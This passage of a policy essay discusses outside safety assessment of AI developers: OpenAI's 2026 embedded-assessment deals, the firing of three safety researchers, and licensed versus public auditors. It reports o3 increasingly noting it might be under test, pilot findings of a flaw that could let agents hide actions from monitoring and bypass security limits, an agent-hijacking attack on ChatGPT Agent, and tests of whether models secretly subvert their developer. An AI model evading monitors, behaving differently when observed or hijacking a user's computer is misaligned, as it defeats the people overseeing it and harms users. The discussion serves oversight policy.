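One argument for going further is that a model may show a worrying tendency halfway through training but no visible sign of it by the end. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An inspector who sees only the finished model cannot trace such changes.

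The evaluation company Apollo Research has proposed ways to make this kind of inspection acceptable to developers, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues adopt them. Developers could first run the evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints. Evaluators could later inspect a random sample of training tasks, because the tasks are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. Testing would run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

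Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, because developers constantly change their internal systems and a visit every few months would miss some of those changes. They want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's staff who do similar work, and they want developers to explain any refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

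Another option is an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication altogether. More companies might take part, but if a developer used the clause, the public would learn only that an assessment had happened. Assessing models only when the developer asks has a similar flaw, because companies may invite inspectors when they expect good results.

A pilot at OpenAI fell well short of these standards for publication. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring. They worked under escort on devices that never left the building, and had access to internal code and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions.

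OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

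| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Pre-approved staff contacts; OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
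| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will report its findings to the public as well as the company. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

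Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

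This is more than any government is publicly known to have obtained from OpenAI, but critics say it is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee not on its approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

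The approved list is probably the most damaging of these limits, because the staff a company puts forward may not be the ones who know most. OpenAI's responders, for example, knew more about the agents' message board than the company's leaders did.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Approving inspectors is not unusual in itself, since countries can also reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

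OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

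### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, between Altman's pledge and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Both believe they were really dismissed for advocating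 safety.

OpenAI says its investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it has not publicly described what else the researchers did. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations on outside evaluation.

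Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether Korbak and Balesni broke a rule that OpenAI was entitled to enforce or whether OpenAI used a rule as a pretext. Either way, employees now know that contact with an evaluator can be followed by dismissal, and they may say less in interviews. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, and legal protection for those who follow them, would reduce the fear of dismissal. Employees who talk to government inspectors would need the same protections.

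### What does a government get from a private assessor?

A government with no right to an assessor's findings sees only what is made public. In the July pilot, officials who read the summary could not tell what was missing from it. Asking the developer may not help either, as the British committee found when it wanted METR's full report on Anthropic.

Officials have some indirect ways to seek the full report. The European Commission could ask a developer for it if the Commission needed it to judge compliance with the AI Act, and an American attorney general could try to subpoena it. But officials need to know that a report exists, and the developer keeps control of any notes that never leave its building.

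Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to the company's board and, if neither acts, to a government body. They would add the last step later, because companies might refuse to host evaluators who can report them. That may be true while assessments are voluntary, but without that step the developer being assessed largely decides whether to involve the government. A law could remove that choice by requiring evaluators to report imminent dangers directly to the government.

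Private assessments are still useful to officials. They train people who could later become public inspectors, and they test arrangements that a statute could adopt. They also weaken the claim that no outsider can safely see a developer's code and training records.

### Licensed auditors or public inspectors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a market of private auditors, commercial and non-profit, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They argue this would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise and keep up with the technology.

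One proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can provide. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which the proposal recommends soon for the leading developers, uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

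Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on risk frameworks.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for the company as from auditing it. Even with this oversight, the board found in 2023 that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, although it deliberately picks riskier audits. AI auditors would also be tempted to please the clients who pay them, with only a handful of clients to choose from. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for other ways of paying auditors.

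Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose a different division of labour in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which compares nine auditing systems in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the risks are high and the information is sensitive. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security. Public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff, whereas 40 people worked on AI safety at the AI Office.

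Government testers have shown they can do difficult technical work. In 2025 the American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer in that session, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

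The division that Stein and colleagues propose seems the better starting point for the most dangerous questions. A private auditor cannot freely use classified intelligence or order a company to stop a test, and a government that has never examined a frontier model itself will struggle to judge an auditor's work. Private firms could take on the much larger volume of routine checks, as long as a public body assigns them to developers, sets their fees and receives every report in full.
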